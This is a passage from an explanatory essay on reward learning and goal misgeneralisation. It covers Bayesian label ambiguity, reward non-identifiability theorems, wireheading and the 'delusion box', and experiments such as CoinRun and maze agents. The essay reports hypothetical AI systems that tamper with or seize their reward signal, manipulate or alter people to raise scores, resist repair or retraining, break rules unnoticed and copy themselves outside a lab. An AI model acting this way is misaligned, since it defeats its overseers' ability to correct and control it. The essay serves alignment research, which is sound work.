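- "The smile of a person who is well" gave it 0.95, and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285.
- The probability of the smile-shaped pattern is now 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.285), or about 0.11.

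A second scene of the same kind would lower it to about 0.006. A single photograph lowered it when a thousand breakfast scenes could not, which is a reason to choose training cases that separate the likely hypotheses.

The calculation makes the designers' task look easier than it would be in real training. It includes only two concepts, and the photograph would have supported a third, "a smile that the labeller takes to be sincere", just as much as the intended one. It also assumes that the labeller knew about the quarrel. If the labeller had been fooled and had labelled the scene positive, the probability of the smile-shaped pattern would have risen from 0.7 to about 0.98.

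The priors are also invented, and a neural network doesn't store a number like 0.7. Its architecture, starting weights and the details of its training make some concepts easier for it to learn than others. Finding out which ones requires experiments on which features trained agents pick up.

### The finger and the strawberry

The person who was taken in by the photograph raises a problem that more labels may make worse. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, from a website of explanatory articles about AI alignment, describes it with a strawberry. The designers want a system to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places various objects there in front of a webcam. A second person watches and presses a button whenever they see a strawberry. The button press is the label, and it comes at the end of a long chain of causes:

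1. A farm grows a strawberry.
2. The first person puts it on the pedestal.
3. The second person sees it.
4. The second person judges that it is a strawberry.
5. The second person presses the button.

The designers want the system to value what happens at step 2. But "things that come from strawberry farms", "things that make this person think of a strawberry" and "anything that gets the button pressed" also divide the training cases more or less correctly. A system that had learned the last of these might build a small robot to press the button, because it would value the label itself instead of what the label is meant to indicate.

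The system can also learn the wrong concept because of its own senses, since the webcam gives it a pattern of pixels rather than a strawberry. Arbital's companion article, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes a system that learns to value the pixels and then satisfies that value by putting a picture in front of the camera.

Arbital argues that, for a sufficiently intelligent learner, the later links of the chain have an advantage over "strawberry", even though "strawberry" is the simplest explanation. Whatever makes an object a strawberry also tends to make people press the button, so a concept of what gets the button pressed covers both the strawberries and the mistakes. For example, if the person at the button slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, the label can be explained by what happened in the control room but not by anything about strawberries.

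A learner can treat a single mistake as noise, but mistakes that follow a pattern matter much more. Suppose a learner starts out 1,000 to 1 in favour of "strawberry" over "looks like a strawberry to the person at the button", and again allows for 5% noise. Each time a plastic strawberry fools the person, the label is 19 times more probable under the second concept (0.95 against 0.05). After two plastic strawberries, the odds fall to about 3 to 1. After three, they are about 7 to 1 in favour of the second concept.

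Letting the system make its own test cases doesn't settle which concept it learns either. If it builds a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the person, the person presses the button and the fake is labelled a strawberry. If the system presses the button itself, it gets the label although nobody has seen a strawberry, and the result supports "whatever presses the button" as the concept. Adding a third person with an override only adds another step to the process that produces the label.

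This argument assumes a learner that keeps refining its concept to predict the labels as well as possible and understands people and buttons well enough to do so. A learner with no model of the person at the button couldn't learn to please them. With perfect labels, the later links would have no advantage during training, and inductive bias would have to determine which concept was learned. Arbital doesn't regard the problem as hopeless. Designers might, for instance, stop the concept of a strawberry from growing more complex once the system has learned it well enough. But the problem might appear late. A system that initially understood fruit but not psychology would learn the intended concept because it had no concept that predicted the labels better. It would start to favor a later link only when it became capable enough to consider one.

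### Questions that left no trace

In the cases so far, the designers knew the right answer but failed to convey it. Sometimes they don't have an answer yet. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw her life support. A system trained on perfectly labeled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece might learn to tell the two apart without error, but it still couldn't work out from those pictures whether ending Schiavo's life support was murder.

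In ancient Greece, nobody with brain damage as severe as Terri Schiavo's went on breathing for years, fed through a tube. The questions people raise about her case (whether she could still experience anything, what she would have wanted, who may decide for her) therefore didn't affect which people in the pictures were labeled dead. Her case differs from the molecular smiley face, which anyone would have labeled correctly at once if it had come up, because people had to argue about Schiavo and many still disagree.

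The example is deliberately hard, since pictures of the living and the dead contain very little about ethics. A system trained on arguments and court cases would have seen most of the relevant considerations, and people do extend what they learned as children to technologies their parents never imagined. But people do this partly by reasoning about what they think, and a system trained only on finished labels has seen no examples of that reasoning. Whatever the training material, some later technology will raise a question it doesn't cover.

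### What the theorems say

Researchers have studied a closely related question mathematically in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system watches someone act and tries to infer the reward function behind the behaviour. In one of the first papers on the subject, Ng and Russell (2000) recognised that the behaviour doesn't determine the reward. The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy equally good.

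Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in inferring a person's rewards from their behavior. The first is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which behavior is best. The second comes from observing the person in too few environments, and observing them in more will remove it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) add a third kind, which arises because people make mistakes and which no amount of observation is guaranteed to remove.

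Behaviour can be modelled as the product of two hidden things, a reward function and a planner that turns it into actions. Suppose a father takes a second slice of cake every Sunday. He may like cake and be good at getting what he wants, he may hate cake and reliably do the opposite of what he wants, or he may want nothing and just take cake on Sundays. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching him for longer would not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

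Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, according to "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", which measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns the father who likes cake into one who hates it, and makes the program hardly any longer. The silly descriptions are also among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. A sensible account of what a person wants is probably longer, because it has to include details of their biases, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for wine or chocolate. This last claim is a conjecture, supported by arguments but not proved.

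*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much about the reward different kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited quantities. This ambiguity is often harmless. If the designers only need the learned reward to find the best policy in the same environment, most kinds of data are enough, because all the rewards that fit the data make the same actions optimal.

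This ambiguity can become serious when the environment changes even a little. Suppose that when the kitchen machine plays music, the daughter dances half the time and sulks half the time. If the true reward is 1 for dancing and 0 for sulking, music is worth 0.5 on average. A reward of −1 for dancing and 2 for sulking has the same average and would lead to the same behaviour in this house. In another house, where the child dances nine times out of ten, music is worth 0.9 under the true reward and −0.7 under the second. Someone who had only seen how an agent behaved in the first house couldn't have known which reward it was following.

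### How far this carries over to a pleasure signal

The kitchen machine has better evidence than that observer because it receives the numbers themselves, a 1 when the daughter dances and a 0 when she sulks. This rules out the rival reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that two things remain undetermined even when a learner sees the exact total reward for every course of events possible in its environment. First, the learner may have shifted some reward from later steps to earlier ones in a way that never changes which policy is best, which does no harm. Second, the reward for anything that could not happen in the training environment is unconstrained. They conclude that if a system moves to an environment where very different things can happen, what it has learned about reward there will depend mostly on its inductive bias.

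The theorem puts Yudkowsky's argument in mathematical form and has similar limits. It describes which reward functions fit the data but doesn't predict which one a learner will arrive at. It treats every situation as separate, whereas a neural network applies what it has learned in one situation to others that look similar, which can help or hurt. It also assumes that the learner infers a reward function, but a system trained by reward might end up with only a bundle of dispositions. On the other hand, the theorem assumes unlimited data, which makes the designers' problem look easier than it is, because real training sets are finite and rule out fewer reward functions.

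Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies one step earlier, when the designers or their software decide what number to send. Smiles, complaints and satisfaction scores are all behaviour, and inferring a person's wishes from them requires an assumption about how people express what they want. Software that takes a polite smile for happiness has made the wrong assumption. Observing more smiles won't necessarily correct it, since a happy person and an unhappy but polite one can make the same face.

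People nevertheless read each other's wishes fairly well, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observing behaviour. This gives some support to both sides of the 2006 dispute, since Hibbard could point to a human consensus because people share these assumptions, and Yudkowsky could doubt that a machine would reach the same consensus because it doesn't get them from the labels. A modern language model may have absorbed many of them from human writing before anyone gives it a reward, in which case the labelled cases need to teach it less than either man supposed.

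## Would the system come to value the signal itself?

The chain of causes in Arbital's strawberry example ended when someone pressed a button, and for the kitchen machine it ends when a +1 is recorded in memory. Some researchers have argued that a capable enough machine would take control of the +1 and neglect the family. Others think this argument confuses the signal that trains a system with what the system learns to value.

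### If reward is the goal by definition

In his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter set out AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it, but researchers can use it to study what perfect reward maximisation would look like. Hutter noted that a very intelligent agent whose rewards come from people could get more reward by manipulating or threatening them.

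In his 2011 paper "Learning What to Value", Daniel Dewey argued that even if engineers arrange for reward to follow whenever people get what they want, the agent's goal is still the reward. It will serve people only while doing so brings it the most reward. Dewey preferred an agent that starts out uncertain about what to value and learns it from evidence.

Hibbard cited both works when he withdrew his own proposal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admits that his machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. Suppose the father in the kitchen wants to write a novel, and his life satisfaction is 5 out of 10 because he never gets round to it. The machine could spend years helping him write, but if it could remove his ambition instead, it might raise his score to 9 within days.

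A better recogniser wouldn't prevent this, because the machine wouldn't have to misread anyone. The altered father is a real person and really is satisfied. Hibbard's 2004 safeguard, correction by human agreement, wouldn't help much either, because he would agree that he was satisfied. Hibbard still denied that his machine would fill the galaxy with smiley faces, but he called that argument moot because he had found a real error.

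### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what happens when an agent can change what reaches its senses without changing the world. They placed a program, called the delusion box, between the environment and the agent. The box at first passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it at every step. A kitchen machine with a delusion box could leave the camera picture alone and replace every reward with 1, the highest possible reward in their model.

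They compared four agents, all based on AIXI, that differ mainly in what counts as success.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Shows itself the observations that count as reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
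| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, because the box would hide what it wants to learn |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists to use it. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work, without the box. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Honest work is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, generously assuming it earns the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if P > 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time P passes two thirds. If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91.

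Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a drug user who can still reason and still receives information about the world. They then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. Once the box supplies a constant reward of 1, the agent can lose reward only if something changes its code. It would therefore have a reason to stop anyone from repairing it, so it wouldn't be harmless.

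These results follow closely from how Ring and Orseau defined their agents. They made received reward the reinforcement-learning agent's only measure of success, so nothing can beat an endless supply of 1s, and they assumed that the agent had explored enough to discover the box. But two of the agents that used the box had no reward signal. Their measure of success, like the reinforcement-learning agent's, depended on their own observations, which the box could fake.

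Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* addresses this problem by calculating an agent's success from its model of the environment. A machine that scores a plan by whether its world model predicts a thriving family gains nothing from pictures it knows to be false. The method needs an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

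### Learning where the reward comes from

An agent might also have to work out what its reward represents. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent can never separate the reward signal from what it represents. The kitchen machine might consider two hypotheses: its reward reflects how the family is doing, or its reward is whatever number reaches its memory. Both hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the machine leaves its equipment alone.

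As with the strawberry, the machine's own tests can't establish the intended reading. Getting a +1 for a photograph held up to the camera during a quarrel would count against the first hypothesis, but no result could count against the second, because the machine learns about its reward only from the number in its memory.

The argument that the agent would go on to seize control of its reward rests on six assumptions:

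1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands what it could gain by learning more and what that would cost, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong inductive bias towards the intended hypothesis and against the one about the physical signal.
4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some feat, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
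6. The agent can probably beat a less capable opponent, if winning is possible at all.

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary, gives internet access as an example of something that would give an agent many possible actions. It compares trying to stop such an agent to playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would also compete with people for resources such as energy. More resources can always make the signal a little safer from interruption.

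The assumption about inductive bias is the hardest to judge, because nobody can settle it by reasoning about the training cases. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen guessed how often it would fail for very advanced agents that people might run without trying to avoid this problem. He gave a 25% chance that it fails for at least 35% of them and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%, and described all his figures as biased towards optimism. He had no measurements of such agents to base these guesses on.

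### Reward as something that changes the learner

The best-known objection is that training doesn't produce an agent that wants reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had gone there thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the reward would have strengthened that thought and made the person slightly more of a reward seeker.

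The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was probably about trash. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner questions whether it would then seize the button. If it can plan, it will foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a machine that presses buttons and leave the trash where it was, which is a bad outcome by its present values.

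Turner argues that when training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it favors agents that seek something that always accompanies reward just as strongly as agents that seek reward itself. If the only red object in a maze is the goal, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes and produced animals that want food and company.

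Turner accepts the theoretical result that AIXI would kill its makers and wirehead forever, but he denies that trained systems come to resemble AIXI as they improve. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a world model. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a later forum question, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with him and thought reward was the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

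Cohen's essay gives a different reply, using the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to use its first attempts at each game to find out what earns reward, and then pursue it. An agent that is good at many such tasks must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately, and Cohen expects it to try the same strategy elsewhere. He also rejects the comparison with people, because people have innate instincts, some of which may cancel the urge to pursue reward for its own sake.

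The video games show that a versatile agent must be able to work out what counts as success, but not that it would prefer a false score to a real success. A reader of Cohen's essay gave the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses them because he also knows that they would change what he cares about.

The two sides may disagree more about why the machine would take control of the button than about whether it would. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, a fellow researcher, who thought that even an AI that didn't value the signal would probably want control of the button, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. The trainer would lose the button either way, but the robot would then press it all day only if it valued the signal. If it valued tidiness, it would keep collecting trash.

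### Helping earns 1, tampering earns 10

Suppose that each day the kitchen machine can either help the family, which earns a reward of 1, or tamper with the face-reading software, which earns 10. It has helped many times, so the learned value of helping is 1. It has never tampered, so the learned value of tampering is still 0, where it started. The machine picks the action with the higher learned value, so it helps. It will keep helping indefinitely, because a reward it has never received can't change its learned values.

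Now suppose that it tampers once by accident. With a learning rate of 0.2, and with no later reward to take into account, the update gives:

V(tamper) = 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2

Tampering now has a value of 2 and helping has a value of 1, so the next day the machine tampers on purpose. The value of tampering rises to 3.6, then to 4.88, and keeps climbing towards 10. With a learning rate of 0.05, it would take three accidents for the value of tampering to exceed that of helping, rising from 0 to 0.5, then to about 0.98, and then to about 1.43.

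Such accidents are likely if the machine explores at random, as many learning systems do to discover better actions. If it has a 1% chance of trying the tampering each day, the chance that it has done so at least once is 63% after 100 days and more than 99% after 500. Mathematical guarantees that a learner will find the best policy usually require it to try everything. Turner says that a person who learned that way would end up travelling across the world to take cocaine, and that a real machine that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He advises keeping the button away from the machine until it can foresee what pressing the button would do.

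If the machine can plan, it may learn that tampering would give it a reward of 10 without ever receiving that reward, perhaps by reading the software's manual. Its choice depends on how it scores plans. A machine that scores them by predicted reward, like AIXI, compares 10 with 1 and tampers at the first opportunity. A machine that scores them by its learned values might give 1 to a plan that leaves the family doing well and 0 to one that leaves the family neglected but puts a high number in memory. It would then help the family, even though it knew that tampering would give it the 10.

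In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would rate the drug highly, but the person acts on learned values that rate it badly. Some people go further and change their own reward function to match their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

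A value function can also give weight to both the family's well-being and the signal. Suppose the machine values the family's well-being at 0.8 and each unit of the signal at 0.2. Helping then scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Tampering does nothing for the family but produces ten units of the signal, so it scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. The machine tampers, even though the family accounts for four fifths of what it values on an ordinary day. If the family counted for 0.95 and each unit of the signal for only 0.05, helping would win by 1 to 0.5. Turner expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary values related to reward. Even a weak value can determine what the agent does if tampering pushes the signal far beyond its usual range.

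In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose designing planners to judge every possible future by their current reward function. Such a planner gains nothing by rewriting the function, because it would judge the result by the old version. The design gives less protection against tampering with the function's inputs. If the function scores camera images, for example, a photograph of smiling people held in front of the camera would still score well.

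### Too much updating and too little

Whether the kitchen machine helped or tampered depended partly on which updates it had received. Byrnes focuses on updating in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, where he considers a machine that keeps learning both facts and desires for as long as it runs, so that its desires fit the reward function more and more closely.

The machine's values can match the reward signal too closely. Suppose the face-reading software gives +1 for forced smiles. Each time the machine happens to cause one, it comes to value forced smiles more and gets better at producing them. With enough experience, its desires match the reward function, including every error in it. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. It leads to specification gaming, in which the machine earns high reward in a way the designers did not want. He counts wireheading as a special case of specification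 gaming. He compares the learning process to a river flowing to the sea. If designers block one route, they should expect the water to find another.

Designers could instead stop updating the machine's desires while letting it keep learning facts. Ordinary machine learning uses a similar technique, early stopping, which works when a system learns the true, simple pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that desires form in that order. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require the machine to model what someone else believes. He expects the machine to learn not to get caught first, because that desire is directly connected to something visible, the other person's annoyance. If so, stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

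Halting the updates also makes the outcome depend on the order of training. Suppose two identical kitchen machines go through the same two months in opposite orders. The reward function rewards quiet in the month when the baby is ill and music in the month when there are parties. If the designers freeze both machines' desires after the first month, one will value quiet and the other music. Byrnes considers this a minor problem, though it makes a frozen system harder to predict. For a fully updated system, people can at least read the reward function and ask what would score highest.

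Byrnes is more worried about how a frozen desire would apply to new situations, a problem called concept extrapolation. A machine that values "flourishing" values several things that usually go together. New technology may separate them, and the frozen system no longer gets any reward from which it could learn which ones to follow. It might then form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. Byrnes expects blatant failures here, but admits that this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

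Byrnes's account allows for both sides of the earlier dispute. In his account, a machine whose desires keep updating moves towards the reward maximiser that worried Hutter and Dewey, and the risk is specification gaming. Early desires that survive resemble the values Turner expects, but their failure to update can lead to goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes doesn't claim to know a safe point between the two.

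### An agent that avoids what would change it

The machine may also have an interest in which updates it receives. A human example is Byrnes, who has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, which means avoiding a situation because its reward would change one's desires.

A kitchen machine that understood its own learning rule could reason in the same way. It might foresee that tampering once would raise the value it places on tampering from 0 to 2, and that it would then tamper every day and never help again. By its present values, a hundred days of helping are worth 100 and a hundred days of tampering are worth 0, so it has a good reason not to try tampering. It might also set its own learning rate to zero.

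The designers would welcome this foresight if the machine already valued the right thing. If it had come to value smiles instead, the same foresight would lead it to avoid the experiences that could correct it. Byrnes describes a man leading a disarmament project who is offered a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the project to succeed. A machine with strong desires about the distant future would likewise refuse its designers' offer to retrain it.

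Byrnes considers this resistance a very strong default, but not a certainty. People often accept that their desires will change over the decades, and attribute this to getting older and wiser. A machine might likewise accept some changes because of its other desires, or it might want to prevent a change but be unable to.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

All the kitchen machine's rewards depend on what happens in the room. Byrnes calls such rewards behaviourist because they depend only on a system's actions and the state of the world. He expects them to fail by teaching an AI to break rules unnoticed. For example, an AI in a laboratory breaks a minor rule without anyone noticing and gets what it wanted. Because no penalty follows, it comes to value breaking rules unnoticed a little more. Over time it moves on to larger violations, and might eventually copy itself to computers outside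 the laboratory.

A non-behaviourist reward also depends on what the system is thinking. To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being called Omega offering him a button. Pressing it will prevent 100,000 people from ever catching HIV, but a speck of dust will irritate the eye of an alien too far away for anyone ever to meet. He presses it. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out. He finds the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant in itself, and he counts that displeasure as part of his brain's reward.

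It is less obvious why the displeasure would last. Suppose harming someone has a learned value of −1 because earlier victims were present and visibly hurt. If the learner then harms ten absent people and receives a reward of 0 each time, a learning rate of 0.2 shrinks the value to about −0.11. Byrnes's hypothesis is that the human brain prevents this by updating its response to other people only when the senses detect a person. With no one there, the learning rate is zero and the value stays at −1. The thought of someone's suffering can still trigger the learned response.

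A response that updates so selectively can also preserve mistakes. Someone who is terrified of spiders feels alarm at the idea of one, and nothing in the brain marks that alarm as wrong. Encountering thousands of harmless garden spiders may not correct it, and the person may need carefully designed therapy.

Byrnes thinks rewards of this kind are necessary for a safe system that learns by reinforcement, but not sufficient. Curiosity rewards, for example, also depend on what a system is thinking, and he says they make the problem worse. One reader objected that for most of history people lived beside slaves, saw them suffer and felt little compassion, so perceiving a victim directly can't be enough to produce it. To use such rewards in a machine, designers would also need a way to read its thoughts reliably enough to reward them.

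### Conditions that favour each outcome

An agent's risk of learning to tamper with its signal depends partly on whether its training ends. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent with a training cut-off stops learning before deployment and only acts afterward. If it never tampered during training, a later accident can't teach it to. A system that keeps learning while it acts, as people do, can pick up the habit at any time.

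The range of tasks matters too. Turner allows that an agent trained on both mazes and sonnets might learn to think about reward, because thoughts about reward could help with both tasks, while thoughts about walls help only with mazes and thoughts about rhyme only with sonnets. He adds that the agent's other thoughts are still reinforced as well. He also notes that he did not analyse reinforcement learning in a language model that has already learned from human text. Such a model has probably read about reward before it receives any, so training may be able to strengthen its thoughts about reward from the start.

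| Condition | Favours valuing the signal | Favours valuing something that went with it |
|---|---|---|
| How the system scores plans | By predicted reward | By learned values |
| First contact with the signal | By accident, early in training | After it can foresee the effects |
| Range of tasks | Many, with little in common except reward | Few and similar |
| Updating of desires | Continues without limit | Stops, or the agent avoids it |
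| Size of the signal | Tampering can push it far above its usual range | A limit keeps it within that range |

The conditions in the right-hand column keep a machine from valuing the signal itself, but they don't ensure that it values the intended concept. A kitchen machine that met all of them might still value smiles, laughter or the grandmother's car.

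## What do trained game and maze agents turn out to pursue?

Researchers can test what small agents that play simple video games have learned to value. They train an agent in levels where two features always appear together, then put it in levels where the features appear separately and see which one it heads for.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the right end of every training level. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agent still got past the monsters, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

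This is goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct and the agent kept its skills, but it used them to pursue something else. To distinguish this from an agent merely getting stuck in unfamiliar levels, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were trying to reach a particular square with how probable it would be if it were following a mechanical rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for the path of an agent that got stuck.

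Measuring how often the agent got the coin would have hidden the failure, because an agent heading for the end of a level often runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even that small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

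When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. The amount of variety needed differs between games. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that ordinary training can leave a proxy in place if the levels that would expose it are rare enough.

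Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent's value function assigned high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest values when the agent was touching the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, moving away from the place its value function rated highest. Its policy had learned to move right, while its value function had learned something like "be at the wall", so even this simple agent had no single learned goal.

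Another game shows how a means can become a goal. The agent needed keys to open chests, but only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

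### A network that sometimes wants the cheese

Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested one of these networks with the cheese elsewhere. The agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the network at some point had to turn either towards the cheese or towards the corner. Using only three distances, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for the number of steps to reach it. They concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending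 on the context. This resembles the bundle of dispositions that the kitchen machine might have learned, with nearby cheese triggering one disposition and its absence another.

They also looked inside the network. At a layer about halfway through, its activity forms 128 grids, called channels, and in 11 of them the active spots followed the cheese around the maze. Replacing the activity in those 11 channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activity values high was often enough to send the network to a place the researchers chose. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

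Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal, but the channels might just record where the cheese is. Editing them may have changed the network's information rather than its goal, just as someone who hears that a restaurant has moved will walk to the new address without being any hungrier. A later project on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found channels in the last convolutional layer that seem to mean "go up" or "go right". These channels pointed to the cheese when it was in the top right region and often to the corner when it wasn't.

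### Colour, shape and luck

The features an agent uses may not match the ones its designers named. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze to find out why. An agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue grids, and a yellow object appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that looks only at the red grid can therefore find a yellow line. It would also find a yellow gem, but it might miss a green line.

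Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the mazes it sees. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of this to which colour grid each agent happened to rely on. An agent that seemed to care about shape might just have been using the green grid.

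Some agents behaved in ways that hardly any others did. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If kitchen machines varied like this, a test on one would be weak evidence about another, even if both had learned from the same family.

### Brown and Young's mazes

These studies mostly tested one pair of features at a time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked more broadly whether the sequence of goals an agent was trained on can predict what it will pursue in new situations.

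Their agents moved around 8-by-8 mazes. Each training maze contained one rewarded object, which was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Reaching it earned +1, and each step that didn't reach it earned -0.1. The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second object, either red or black, making 96 more agents. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. Another 190 agents also saw a distractor, an object that brought no reward.

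Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. One new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, and each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The difference between two scores predicts the choice, so an agent should choose an object with a 200-point lead about 76% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across all 298 agents, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. One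 ranking of objects therefore describes most of an agent's choices, which suggests that its preferences are more orderly than a loose bundle of dispositions, although the ranking can still be wrong.

Brown and Young found four main patterns in the rankings:

- **Shape usually counted for more than colour.** The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things.
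- **Early values persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.
- **An existing value got in the way of new ones.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.
- **More varied training led agents to pursue more things.** Agents whose training objects had included more different colours and shapes went after more of the test objects.

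The preference for shape is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Their agents may have preferred colour partly because the game shrank the image, which often made the line invisible to them. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed that difference in visibility, and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The two groups also used different networks and objects, so neither result supports a general rule that agents prefer shape or colour.

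### The rule behind the blocking effect

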